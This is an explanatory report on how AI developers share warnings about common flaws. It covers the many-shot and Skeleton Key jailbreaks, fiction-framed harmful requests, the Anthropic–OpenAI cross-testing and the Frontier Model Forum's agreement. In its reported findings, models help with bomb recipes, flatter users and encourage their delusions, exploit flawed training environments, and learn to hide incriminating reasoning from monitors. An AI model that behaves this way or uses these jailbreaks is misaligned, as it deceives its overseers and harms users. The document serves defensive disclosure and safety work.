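# How AI Developers Warn One Another About Shared Vulnerabilities and Failure Causes

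## What a shared AI failure is, and how a warning travels

Companies that build large AI models tend to build them in similar ways, so a weakness that one company finds in its own model may also exist in a competitor's. Suppose developer A sells a chat model that should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A's testers find that the model gives the explanation when a user asks for it as a scene in a novel. A's engineers trace the failure to the automated grader that scored the model's practice answers during training, which gave high marks to anything written as fiction without checking the content. Developer B trained its model with a grader of much the same design. B's model is already on sale, and because B's own tests have found nothing, nobody at B has a reason to look again.

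A could tell B about the problem directly or through an organization to which both belong. An outside researcher could report the weakness to both companies, or B could read about it in the press after someone has exploited it. Software companies have had channels for such warnings for decades, and AI developers are now building their own, largely by copying them. A channel works if its warnings let B check its own model and correct what it believed about that model.

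### Flaws, causes and incidents

People who write about AI failures use several terms that seem interchangeable. The case of A and B helps distinguish them.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm, with or without an attacker | A's model explains the nerve agent inside a story |
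| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit on purpose | The same behaviour, since a malicious user can ask for the story |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | The model stays on sale with the flaw in it |
| Incident | A real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy | A user obtains the instructions |
| Failure cause | The feature of training, design, tooling or operation that produced the failure | The grader that ignored content |

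The first four meanings broadly follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in almost the same words and notes that safety engineers favour the first term and security professionals the second. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), defined a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. That definition would exclude A's grader, because a grader is a condition of training and not something the model does. The wider definition is more useful for warnings between companies, since B needs to hear about the grader.

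A shared flaw is one present in more than one developer's systems. A notice is a message telling a developer about a flaw or failure cause that its systems may share. What the recipient can do with a notice depends a good deal on what the notice contains.

If A sends only the prompt about the novel, B's staff can try it within minutes. The prompt is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. If B's model refuses, B has learned little, because a different story or a poem might still work. If the model complies, B can block that prompt and its close relatives, but may then train its next model with the same grader. If A writes instead that its grader rewarded fiction whatever the fiction contained, B can inspect its own grader without a working prompt and can find failures that A never saw. This second message is harder for A to send, because A must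 first trace the cause, which it may get wrong, and then describe part of its training to a competitor.

Some shared failures are caused by a training error, so there is no prompt for one developer to send another. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a model means to misbehave. If the reward a model earns in training depends on the text, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its scoring process had been given the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same technical error had affected two other models and had gone unnoticed for a long time, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety research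 group Redwood Research. The post praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided the mistake, but OpenAI later found that it had made it too. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists several affected released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and credits a new automated detector with the discovery. The two cases illustrate a shared failure cause, though they are no evidence that a warning passed between the companies. A useful warning would have had to tell the other developer to check whether its graders could read the chain of thought.

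### Why two developers may share a flaw

Developers train with similar methods, so a scoring scheme that teaches one model to cheat can teach another to do the same. They gather data from much the same public internet, so they pick up many of the same errors. They run common open-source software, and a bug in a library reaches everyone who uses it. They may also hire the same contractors to build test environments or write training examples, so one contractor's mistake can enter several companies' work.

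IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives some direct support to the point about training methods. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a varied set of models, including some that reason step by step, in environments with known weaknesses. Almost all of the models learned to exploit those weaknesses. On software, Cattell and colleagues point to catalogued vulnerabilities in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that much AI work depends on.

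Broader evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected from random choice. Having the same maker added about 7 percentage points and having the same base architecture about 8, so most of the excess over chance has some other source. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, which is a concern because the leading developers have the most accurate models. In a second set of 71 models, one from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two, so a developer relying on published documentation to decide whom to warn would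 have missed that pair.

Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. These findings all concern wrong answers, however, which are quite different from security flaws. The degree of similarity also depends on the baseline. Many models will miss some questions simply because they are hard, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about similarity can change drastically with assumptions about what to expect. Similarity gives A a reason to warn B, but only a test can show whether B has the flaw.

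### The software practice that AI developers copy

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the affected makers first, and the public after the makers have had time to respond. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases since 1988 and wrote the standard manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC describes the process as someone finding a vulnerability and then repeatedly asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" These questions are easiest to answer with one finder and one vendor, which older guidance mostly assumed. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, later issued guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors at once, Security Magazine reported. When a flaw is in a component, the people to tell include every company that has built the component into its own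 product, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains, and the finder may not know who they are. AI developers have a harder version of this problem, because one developer can rarely see how another trained its model.

An embargo is the agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it confidential. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* treats it as an informal agreement among peers, not a legally binding non-disclosure contract. One party proposes an end date, and the others accept or refuse. Any party may later propose a new date, but the old one stands until the parties agree to replace it. CERT/CC advises a vendor who wants more time to accept the proposed date and then ask for an extension, because a short embargo is usually better than none. When many vendors are involved, the embargo is meant to last until as many as possible have had a fair chance to produce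 a fix. CERT/CC's *Early Termination* gives the usual reasons it may end sooner: other people find the flaw and do not cooperate, a participant leaks it, or attackers discover it on their own.

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that has given each known software vulnerability an identifier since 1999, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same problem. A record holds the identifier, a short description and references, but not the fix, the impact or the technical detail, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Problems that a vendor can fix independently normally get separate records, unless they come from a shared codebase, library, protocol or standard. The programme publishes no details until a public reference exists, so a CVE record usually follows the private warning and cannot replace it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI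 Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 entries for 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) counts more than 530 organisations with authority to issue identifiers. CVE was designed for code, and flaws in trained models fit it imperfectly.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange security warnings. The idea dates from a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the government asked each critical industry to set one up. NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, described the job as gathering, analysing, sanitising and distributing information about vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions. Most centres now take reports and send out warnings around the clock, according to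 the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Sanitising can keep a member's name and secrets out of a warning, which makes members more willing to report, but it can also remove details other members need to test their own systems.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A developer whose system fails may owe messages to several parties, and only some of those messages help B. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, distinguishes sharing, reporting and response in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing is continuous and goes in every direction, with companies exchanging what they have learned before any particular incident occurs. Reporting begins when an event meets set criteria. The company then informs a public authority, generally because a law requires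 it, and the information flows one way. Response means stopping the damage and repairing it, and falls mainly to the company whose system failed.

If a user got nerve agent instructions from A's model, A might have to report it to a regulator and would certainly have to close the gap. Even if A did both promptly, B would not learn of the flaw unless the regulator passed the news on. If A's testers caught the flaw before anyone used it, A might not have to report it at all. The Forum's brief leaves near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, on the grounds that broad compulsory triggers would discourage companies from volunteering them. That is reasonable, but the Forum's members would also bear the reporting duties, so they gain from keeping the compulsory category small. A can therefore choose whether to share most of the findings that would help B most, which are those made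 before any harm occurs. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share some of these findings.

### How outside news can weaken a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare and tall buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers in these fields maintain a safety case for as long as the system is in use, because the argument can become invalid even if the system doesn't change.

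A warning can act as what assurance engineers call a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which works through an example from small drones, describes a defeater as a condition, an assumption or a gap in the evidence that challenges a claim in an argument. B's safety case might claim that its model will not help users make chemical weapons, and cite as evidence a large set of test prompts that the model refused. That case rests on an assumption, perhaps unwritten, that B's grader checked the content of every kind of answer during training. A's notice about the grader is a defeater for that assumption. B's model and test results have not changed, but if few of the test prompts took the form of fiction, the results now support the claim less than B thought. B can restore the claim by testing with fiction, or by showing that its own grader did check content.

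The chain-of-thought errors show how partial such a repair can be. OpenAI measured how much its graders' scores had depended on the chain of thought and how readable the models' reasoning had remained, and found no clear damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The rest remained because the measurements could have missed a small effect, such as a model learning to drop rare mentions of bad intentions. The same kind of error did less harm to Anthropic's argument than one might expect because, as Redwood Research observed, Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought. A notice weakens a safety case only to the extent that the case relied on whatever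 the notice calls into question, and A cannot know how much it did.

### From detection to reply

A warning has to pass through seven steps between A first noticing the problem and B changing its beliefs, and it can stop at any of them.

1. Detection. Someone has to notice the failure, whether A's testers, an outside researcher or an automated check.
2. Diagnosis. A works out the cause. A company in a hurry may stop once it has blocked the offending prompt, and then the prompt is all it has to pass on.
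3. Decision to share. A settles whether B should know, how much, and when.
4. Delivery. The notice must reach someone at B who can act on it. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, Longpre and colleagues found, and those who receive a report do not by default forward it to other affected groups.
5. Test by the recipient. B examines its own model or training. For the chain-of-thought error, Redwood Research suggested altering the chain of thought alone and seeing whether the score moves, or reading 100 random samples of what the grader receives. The samples would probably have exposed an error affecting 8% of episodes. An earlier slip at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01%, and sampling on that scale would almost certainly have missed it.
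6. Reassessment. B goes back to the safety claims that rested on the doubtful assumption and decides whether they still hold, which a clean test does not always settle.
7. Reply. B tells A what it found. If B used the same kind of grader and its model holds up under thorough testing, A may have blamed the wrong cause. If B finds the flaw in another form, A can go and look for that form in its own model. Without a reply, A may not even know that anyone read the notice.

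## Direct notice from one developer to another

Researchers who find a problem can warn their counterparts at another company directly. In its 2023 policy statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argued that model developers need a "responsible disclosure process" in which they routinely tell each other about any significant risks they discover and the corresponding mitigations. A recipient could then evaluate its own models and put the mitigations in place. Anthropic hoped that this would make current and future models safer and reduce opportunities to misuse deployed models.

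The statement cites coordinated disclosure of software bugs as its precedent. A researcher who finds a bug in a browser tells the browser's maker. But under Anthropic's proposal, a company that finds a risk in its own model would also tell the makers of rival models, even if it has never tested those models.

Anthropic linked the proposal to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, and said it was already piloting the process with other AI labs, which it did not name. It admitted that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like, and promised to experiment and share what it learned with governments and other labs. The statement was three short paragraphs long and left much of the design open. Each company would have to judge for itself which risks were significant, and Anthropic proposed no deadline for sending a notice and no duty to answer one.

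### The many-shot jailbreaking notice of 2024

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, posted on 2 April 2024, describes a jailbreak that depends on the length of the input. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a window held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a long essay. By the time of the post, some held a million, enough for several long novels. Anthropic's researchers found that a kind of input that a model refuses when short can override the model's safety training when very long. Developers had lengthened the window because users wanted it, but this also gave attackers a new method.

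The researchers proposed a cause. Language models can pick up a task from material in the prompt, with no further training, an ability called in-context learning. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, argued that the attack draws on this ability. Their evidence was the way the attack grew stronger with length. They measured how improbable a harmful reply was, as an average negative logarithm of its probability, and found that the figure followed a power law:

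−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the length of the attack, C reflects how well the model resists short attacks, α sets how fast its resistance falls as the attack gets longer, and K is the resistance that remains at any length. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, improved along the same kind of curve. Two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons, and the researchers claimed only "some evidence" of a common mechanism.

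This explanation was more useful to other companies than any particular prompt. In-context learning is a general ability of large language models, and customers rely on it, so any developer that had lengthened its context window had reason to suspect the same weakness before seeing an example of the attack. Anil and colleagues also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family could be broken with shorter attacks than smaller ones, so a developer about to release a bigger model with a longer window could expect the problem to get worse.

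The researchers tested the prediction on Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In a test of malign personality traits, all of them adopted the unwanted behaviour once the attack was long enough. Google DeepMind had also released models with long context windows, but the researchers could not include them because they did not provide the probabilities the method needed. If the proposed cause was right, DeepMind's models were vulnerable too, but someone still had to test them.

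A recipient could also learn which repairs had failed. Anil and colleagues trained models on examples of the attack paired with harmless answers. This made the models more resistant to short attacks but left α almost unchanged, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer input. A shorter context window would stop the attack but make the product less useful. Changing the prompt before the model processed it worked better. In tests on one category of harmful request, deception, adding warnings to the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, though another defence of the same general type only reduced it to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the successful defence would hamper ordinary use, which another developer would need to know before adopting it.

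Anthropic said that it had briefed other AI developers before publication and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers in academia and at competing companies. It said it published the attack because the weakness was hard to fix and more people working on it might find a solution sooner. It also thought others would probably discover the attack soon, since it was simple and resembled short-input attacks already in the literature. Finally, it wanted to encourage a culture in which developers share such findings openly.

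Its remaining reason was that models in 2024 did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on jailbreaks before they did. Anil and colleagues similarly judged that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweighed the risk of wide misuse, partly because few people were yet using such models in high-stakes settings. This argument for publication weakens as models become more capable. A developer with a comparable finding about a more dangerous model might reasonably tell only its competitors, and outsiders would then have even less information than they have in this case.

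Anthropic did not name the companies it briefed about many-shot jailbreaking or say when it briefed them, so they may have had months to prepare or only a day. It also did not report what they tested, what they found or whether they changed anything. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has an entry on the case in its public database of AI incidents and hazards, *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The entry adds nothing on these points and makes a doubtful claim. Its AI-generated summary lists Google DeepMind's models among those affected, although the researchers had been unable to include them in their comparison. The summary also leaves out Meta and Mistral, whose models the researchers did test.

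### What other developers did next

The best evidence of a developer acting on the finding comes from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), Meta's technical paper, cites Anil and colleagues and accepts that models with long context windows are vulnerable unless their developers take specific measures. Meta's engineers trained Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour under such attacks and adapted Anthropic's test to measure the result. They reported that the training had effectively neutralized the attack, even at the greatest length Anthropic had tried.

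Meta took a competitor's finding, checked its own model and published what it found. The paper cites Anthropic's published work, so it doesn't show whether Meta had received the private briefing. Llama 2 could read only 4,096 tokens, which limited how long an attack on it could be. A warning about very long inputs would have seemed less pressing to a developer that offered only that model, but would have become urgent when the developer moved to longer context windows. A developer that receives such a notice therefore needs to keep it where the designers of its next model will look.

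Meta's success with training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that training only delayed the attack. Both could be right if Meta's training worked up to the length Meta tested but failed somewhere beyond it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) later found that attacks of this family often succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B at some lengths and almost never at others. Its tests may differ too much from Meta's to contradict them, but they suggest that a developer who checks one or two lengths could wrongly conclude that its model is safe. Researchers were still looking for a better repair a year after the notice. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes experiments with another round of training on a smaller Llama 3.1 model, designed to work on top of Meta's safety training.

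### Microsoft's notices to other providers

Microsoft sent comparable notices in the same period, and we can infer who received one of them from its account. In April and May 2024, its researchers tested a jailbreak called Skeleton Key and found that it worked on seven models from six other companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft said it shared the research with the affected vendors before publication to help them decide what mitigations they needed. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) reported the disclosure in June, so the vendors had at most about three months' warning, and perhaps much less.

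Microsoft could tell which developers to warn because it had tested their models. Each vendor would have learned that the attack worked on a product it sold, which is a stronger reason to act than a general suspicion that similar models share flaws. But a developer whose model Microsoft had not tested would have had to wait for the public announcement, however vulnerable its model was.

Such a developer could still use the announcement to check its own model. Microsoft had added the attack to PyRIT, its openly available tool for probing AI models, so anyone could run the test. Microsoft also reported that GPT-4 had largely resisted the attack, and took this as a sign that GPT-4's separation of the operator's standing instructions from the user's messages was working. Another company could look at how its own model handled that separation, much as B could inspect its grader in the example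 of the novel.

Microsoft had earlier notified other AI vendors about a jailbreak called Crescendo. It said it had quickly shared its technical findings so that they could determine whether they were affected and act as they saw fit. It also described the vendors' response, which is rare, saying that those it contacted were aware of the potential impact and focused on protecting their platforms. This description is vague and comes from Microsoft rather than the vendors, and it doesn't show whether any of them tested their systems.

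### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more demanding kind of exchange, in which each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published their findings in parallel on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safety filters, which would have interfered with the tests. They also exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

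Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that plays a user and invents situations in which a model might misbehave. The auditor worked from 250 starting instructions and held conversations with each model, most of which ran for 32 turns and some for 80. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without knowing which model had produced them. The researchers had chosen the starting instructions fairly arbitrarily, so they treated clear differences between models as meaningful, but not the absolute scores.

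Anthropic found none of the tested models, its own or OpenAI's, to be "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with plainly harmful requests, including requests for bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged this. A simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests, although it refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

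Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. In the worst cases, which appeared in all the models, a model at first questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions but later encouraged them. Anthropic saw this most often in its own Claude Opus 4 and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The exercise thus showed each company that the flaw was not specific to its own training.

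OpenAI's tests of the Claude models found different strengths and weaknesses. The models followed their standing instructions well when a user tried to talk them out of it, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test whether they invent facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some false statements but made them less useful. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 was among the best performers, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

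Each company's tests reflected its experience with its own models, so some of the good results are less reassuring than they look. OpenAI's red-teamers, staff who attack a model to find its weak points, had developed sequences of messages against particular models, and OpenAI replayed these word for word to Claude. Claude did well, but OpenAI pointed out that a model that resists these sequences may have other vulnerabilities. Anthropic used a text-only set-up built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of transcripts, so some of their failures at complex tasks may be due to the set-up rather than the models.

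The arrangement was also better suited to finding bad behaviour than to explaining it. Both companies worked through public interfaces, and Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. An outside tester can report that a model encourages delusions, but only the company that built the model can examine its training data and graders to find out why.

Both companies reported improvements soon afterwards. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August and said that it was substantially better on sycophancy, invented facts and misuse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It also changed its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, to reduce sycophancy further. It is unclear how much of this the exercise caused. OpenAI said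 that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and GPT-5 was released before the findings became public. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned about limitations in Anthropic's models from OpenAI's results, but did not name a change that followed from a particular result. Each company said publicly what it thought of the other's work, whereas no recipient of the Skeleton Key notice is on record as having responded publicly.

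Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that such closely coordinated work would remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organizing and requires skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardized tools. It also saw a particular role for independent evaluators such as CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes.

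The two companies also remained competitors. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, an extract from an article by the technology site Techzine, reports that shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked access it had given OpenAI, following a dispute over terms of use. The extract is a limited source for the details of the dispute, but it illustrates that either side can end this kind of exchange for reasons unrelated to safety.

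### Publishing a training error

A competitor with access to a model can find a jailbreak for itself, but it has almost no way to find out that the model's developer made a mistake in training, so it depends on the developer to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed the chain-of-thought error described earlier, in which its scoring process received the model's reasoning, in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026. Anyone could read the document, but publishing it is different from directly notifying the people who maintain another company's graders.

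A company that knows about a mistake may still repeat it. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had already reported a smaller case of the same problem in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, and should have changed its development process then. Redwood speculated that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any group could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all the environments. Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

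If that guess is right, it is more useful to another developer than the percentage of affected episodes, because a company that divides its work the same way can ask who is responsible for the check. No developer, including OpenAI, is known to have done so because of Anthropic's disclosure.

### The strengths and limits of direct contact

Direct contact is fast because the sender needs only its own company's permission. No intermediary has to decide whether the finding falls within its remit or rewrite it for a wider audience. Researchers can also discuss the details with each other. Anthropic's work on long inputs included a proposed cause, a method of measurement, fixes that had failed and one that looked promising. A short bulletin would probably have kept the promising fix and left out the failed ones. A recipient might then have spent weeks training its model against the attack before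 discovering that the attack still worked with longer inputs.

It is harder to choose the right recipients. A sender can warn the companies it knows, or the ones whose models it has tested, but both methods favour large and well-known developers. They are likely to miss a small company that builds a product on an open model such as Llama and has no contacts at Anthropic or Microsoft. A sender can rarely see how other companies trained their models, so if it wants to reach everyone affected, it has little choice but to publish, which also informs attackers.

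Private notices also leave no common record. They have no shared identifiers like the CVE numbers assigned to software flaws, so two companies discussing similar jailbreaks may not know whether they mean the same one. Outsiders cannot count the notices or compare how quickly companies responded. When a developer says nothing about a flaw, outsiders cannot tell whether it ignored a warning, tested its model and found no problem, or never heard about the flaw. A company with commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet can therefore do so without visible consequences.

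A developer that sends a notice may know little more than the public about the results, because recipients don't have to reply. Recipients of Anthropic's notice could test Anthropic's theory about in-context learning on models that it could not examine. A long-context model that resisted the attack might have pointed to a better defence. A standing agreement can settle in advance who receives a notice and what they may do with it. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed one in March 2025.

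## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its mandate was to set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined later, bringing the membership to six. The Forum is legally a US business association and has a policy against lobbying, according to its executive director's statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

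The members took until March 2025 to reach an agreement on sharing. Over the preceding year, the Forum worked with their technical experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could tell one another and to establish legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum also tried acting as an intermediary, helping to notify researchers in similar jobs at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports. The announcement does not name the jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether many-shot jailbreaking was one of them. Those briefings covered work that the companies were publishing anyway, while the agreement also gave them a way to share findings they might never publish.

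All six members signed the agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. It is voluntary. The Forum says it enables members to share information and has not said that it ever requires them to. If developers A and B from the earlier example were both members, A would have a way to warn B and some legal protection for doing so, but apparently no duty to.

### What members can share

The agreement covers information unique to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Forum says the agreement is meant to help manage key risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anything a member shares must also belong to one of three categories, which the Forum defines in *FMF Information Sharing*.

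| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Those that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Threats | Threats of unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulation of them | Potential threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators |
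| Capabilities of concern | Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Capabilities related to CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy |

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that under a vague mandate, members may send so much that the useful warnings are hard to find, or a warning may never reach the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it. A short list of risks lets the Forum bring together the teams that work on those risks at each company. The argument is reasonable, but with a narrow scope the boundaries of the three categories matter, since a finding outside them has no agreed route to the other members.

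A's jailbreak, the request for nerve agent instructions inside a novel, clearly belongs in the first category, because jailbreaks are the Forum's first example and a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. A could send the prompt as well as a description of it, since the Forum later mentioned "information and artifacts" when describing the category. A jailbreak that only made the model write insults would fit the category's wording but would hardly serve the agreement's purpose.

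A dangerous capability fits the third category just as clearly. Suppose A's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a company's network and move through it without human help. The model may have no flaw, in that it does exactly what A trained it to do. B would still want to know, because its next model may be able to do the same, and B could test for this before release. But warning B is commercially awkward for A, because it also shows a competitor how far A's unreleased model has advanced.

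The agreement may not cover a training mistake that made a model deceptive. Suppose A's grader rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, and the model learned to mislead users. Read literally, the first category covers the training mistake, because it is a weakness that compromises the model's safety and intended functionality. But all the Forum's examples in that category involve someone attacking a model or trying to get round its safeguards, and A's mistake involved no attacker. A could report data poisoning, which is on the list, if an outsider had planted training examples that taught the model to deceive, but it has to rely on the category's general wording when its own engineers cause the same behaviour by accident.

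A could instead try the third category, which includes "model autonomy" as an example, because a model that deceives its developer may be harder to control. That category would suit a notice about what the model can do, so B would learn that A's model is capable of deception, but it would learn about the grader only if A chose to add the cause.

The error at Anthropic and OpenAI that exposed the chain of thought to graders is also hard to fit into the agreement's categories. It might weaken a developer's ability to detect deception, but it was neither an attack nor a dangerous capability. Neither company has said whether it sent a notice through the Forum. Members may interpret the categories broadly in private, but outsiders can see only the published descriptions, which mainly cover attacks and dangerous capabilities.

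### What recipients may do with it

Members may use information they receive through the agreement only for the nine purposes listed in the Forum's May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and develop intelligence, such as profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change safety-specific development practices, for example by generating training data to close a known gap |
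| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance AI safety research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures on safety and security |
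| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair vulnerabilities or security gaps in its own systems |

These permissions cover almost everything B would need to do after a warning about A's grader. B could inspect its own grader as a vulnerability assessment, write new tests that use fiction, and train its model on better examples. It could probably revise its safety case too, since the list includes internal governance and compliance. But the list does not expressly let B inform its customers or a developer outside the Forum, so B might withdraw a public safety claim without being free to explain why.

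The limits on use also protect A's intellectual property, because B may not use A's description of its grader simply to build a better product. But if B repairs its grader after A's warning, its model may become more useful as well as safer. The Forum has not said publicly how members would settle a dispute over such a case, or what would happen to a member that misused a notice.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure that protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange secure, confidential and within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. It has given few details, so outsiders do not know whether a notice names its sender, whether the Forum's staff check it before passing it on, or who receives it at each company.

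The Forum keeps the exchange separate from compulsory reports to the authorities. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A member might hold back a finding if sharing it could trigger a legal duty to report, and the Forum warned the workshop against designing exchanges that have this effect.

### What members have exchanged

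The Frontier Model Forum first reported results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of 16 February 2026. It said that its members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. In May it said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

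A repository of jailbreaks lets a recipient test its own model against the whole collection and see which prompts work. A model that resists them all may still have other weaknesses, as OpenAI cautioned after testing Claude. The Forum has not said whether members also exchange the causes of the failures. "Enhanced safety protocols" could mean anything from a new way of filtering answers to a change in who reviews a release.

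The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus spreads between cells, for example, might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The resources cover biological and cyber risks, and include datasets for testing models and documents on emerging practice for what models should output. Two companies using the same dataset could find that their models refuse different requests and investigate why. The Forum said in February that it hoped to share more about these resources later in the year. It also planned to give smaller groups of trusted researchers or companies some test material that would be too dangerous to publish.

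The Forum has not published how many notices were sent, how many members sent them, or how long findings took to reach the other members. It has not described any change that a recipient made because of a notice. Readers cannot tell from the progress update whether the six companies exchange findings every week or exchanged only a few files in a year. All the claims of success come from an organization that the participants support, and nobody outside has been able to check them.

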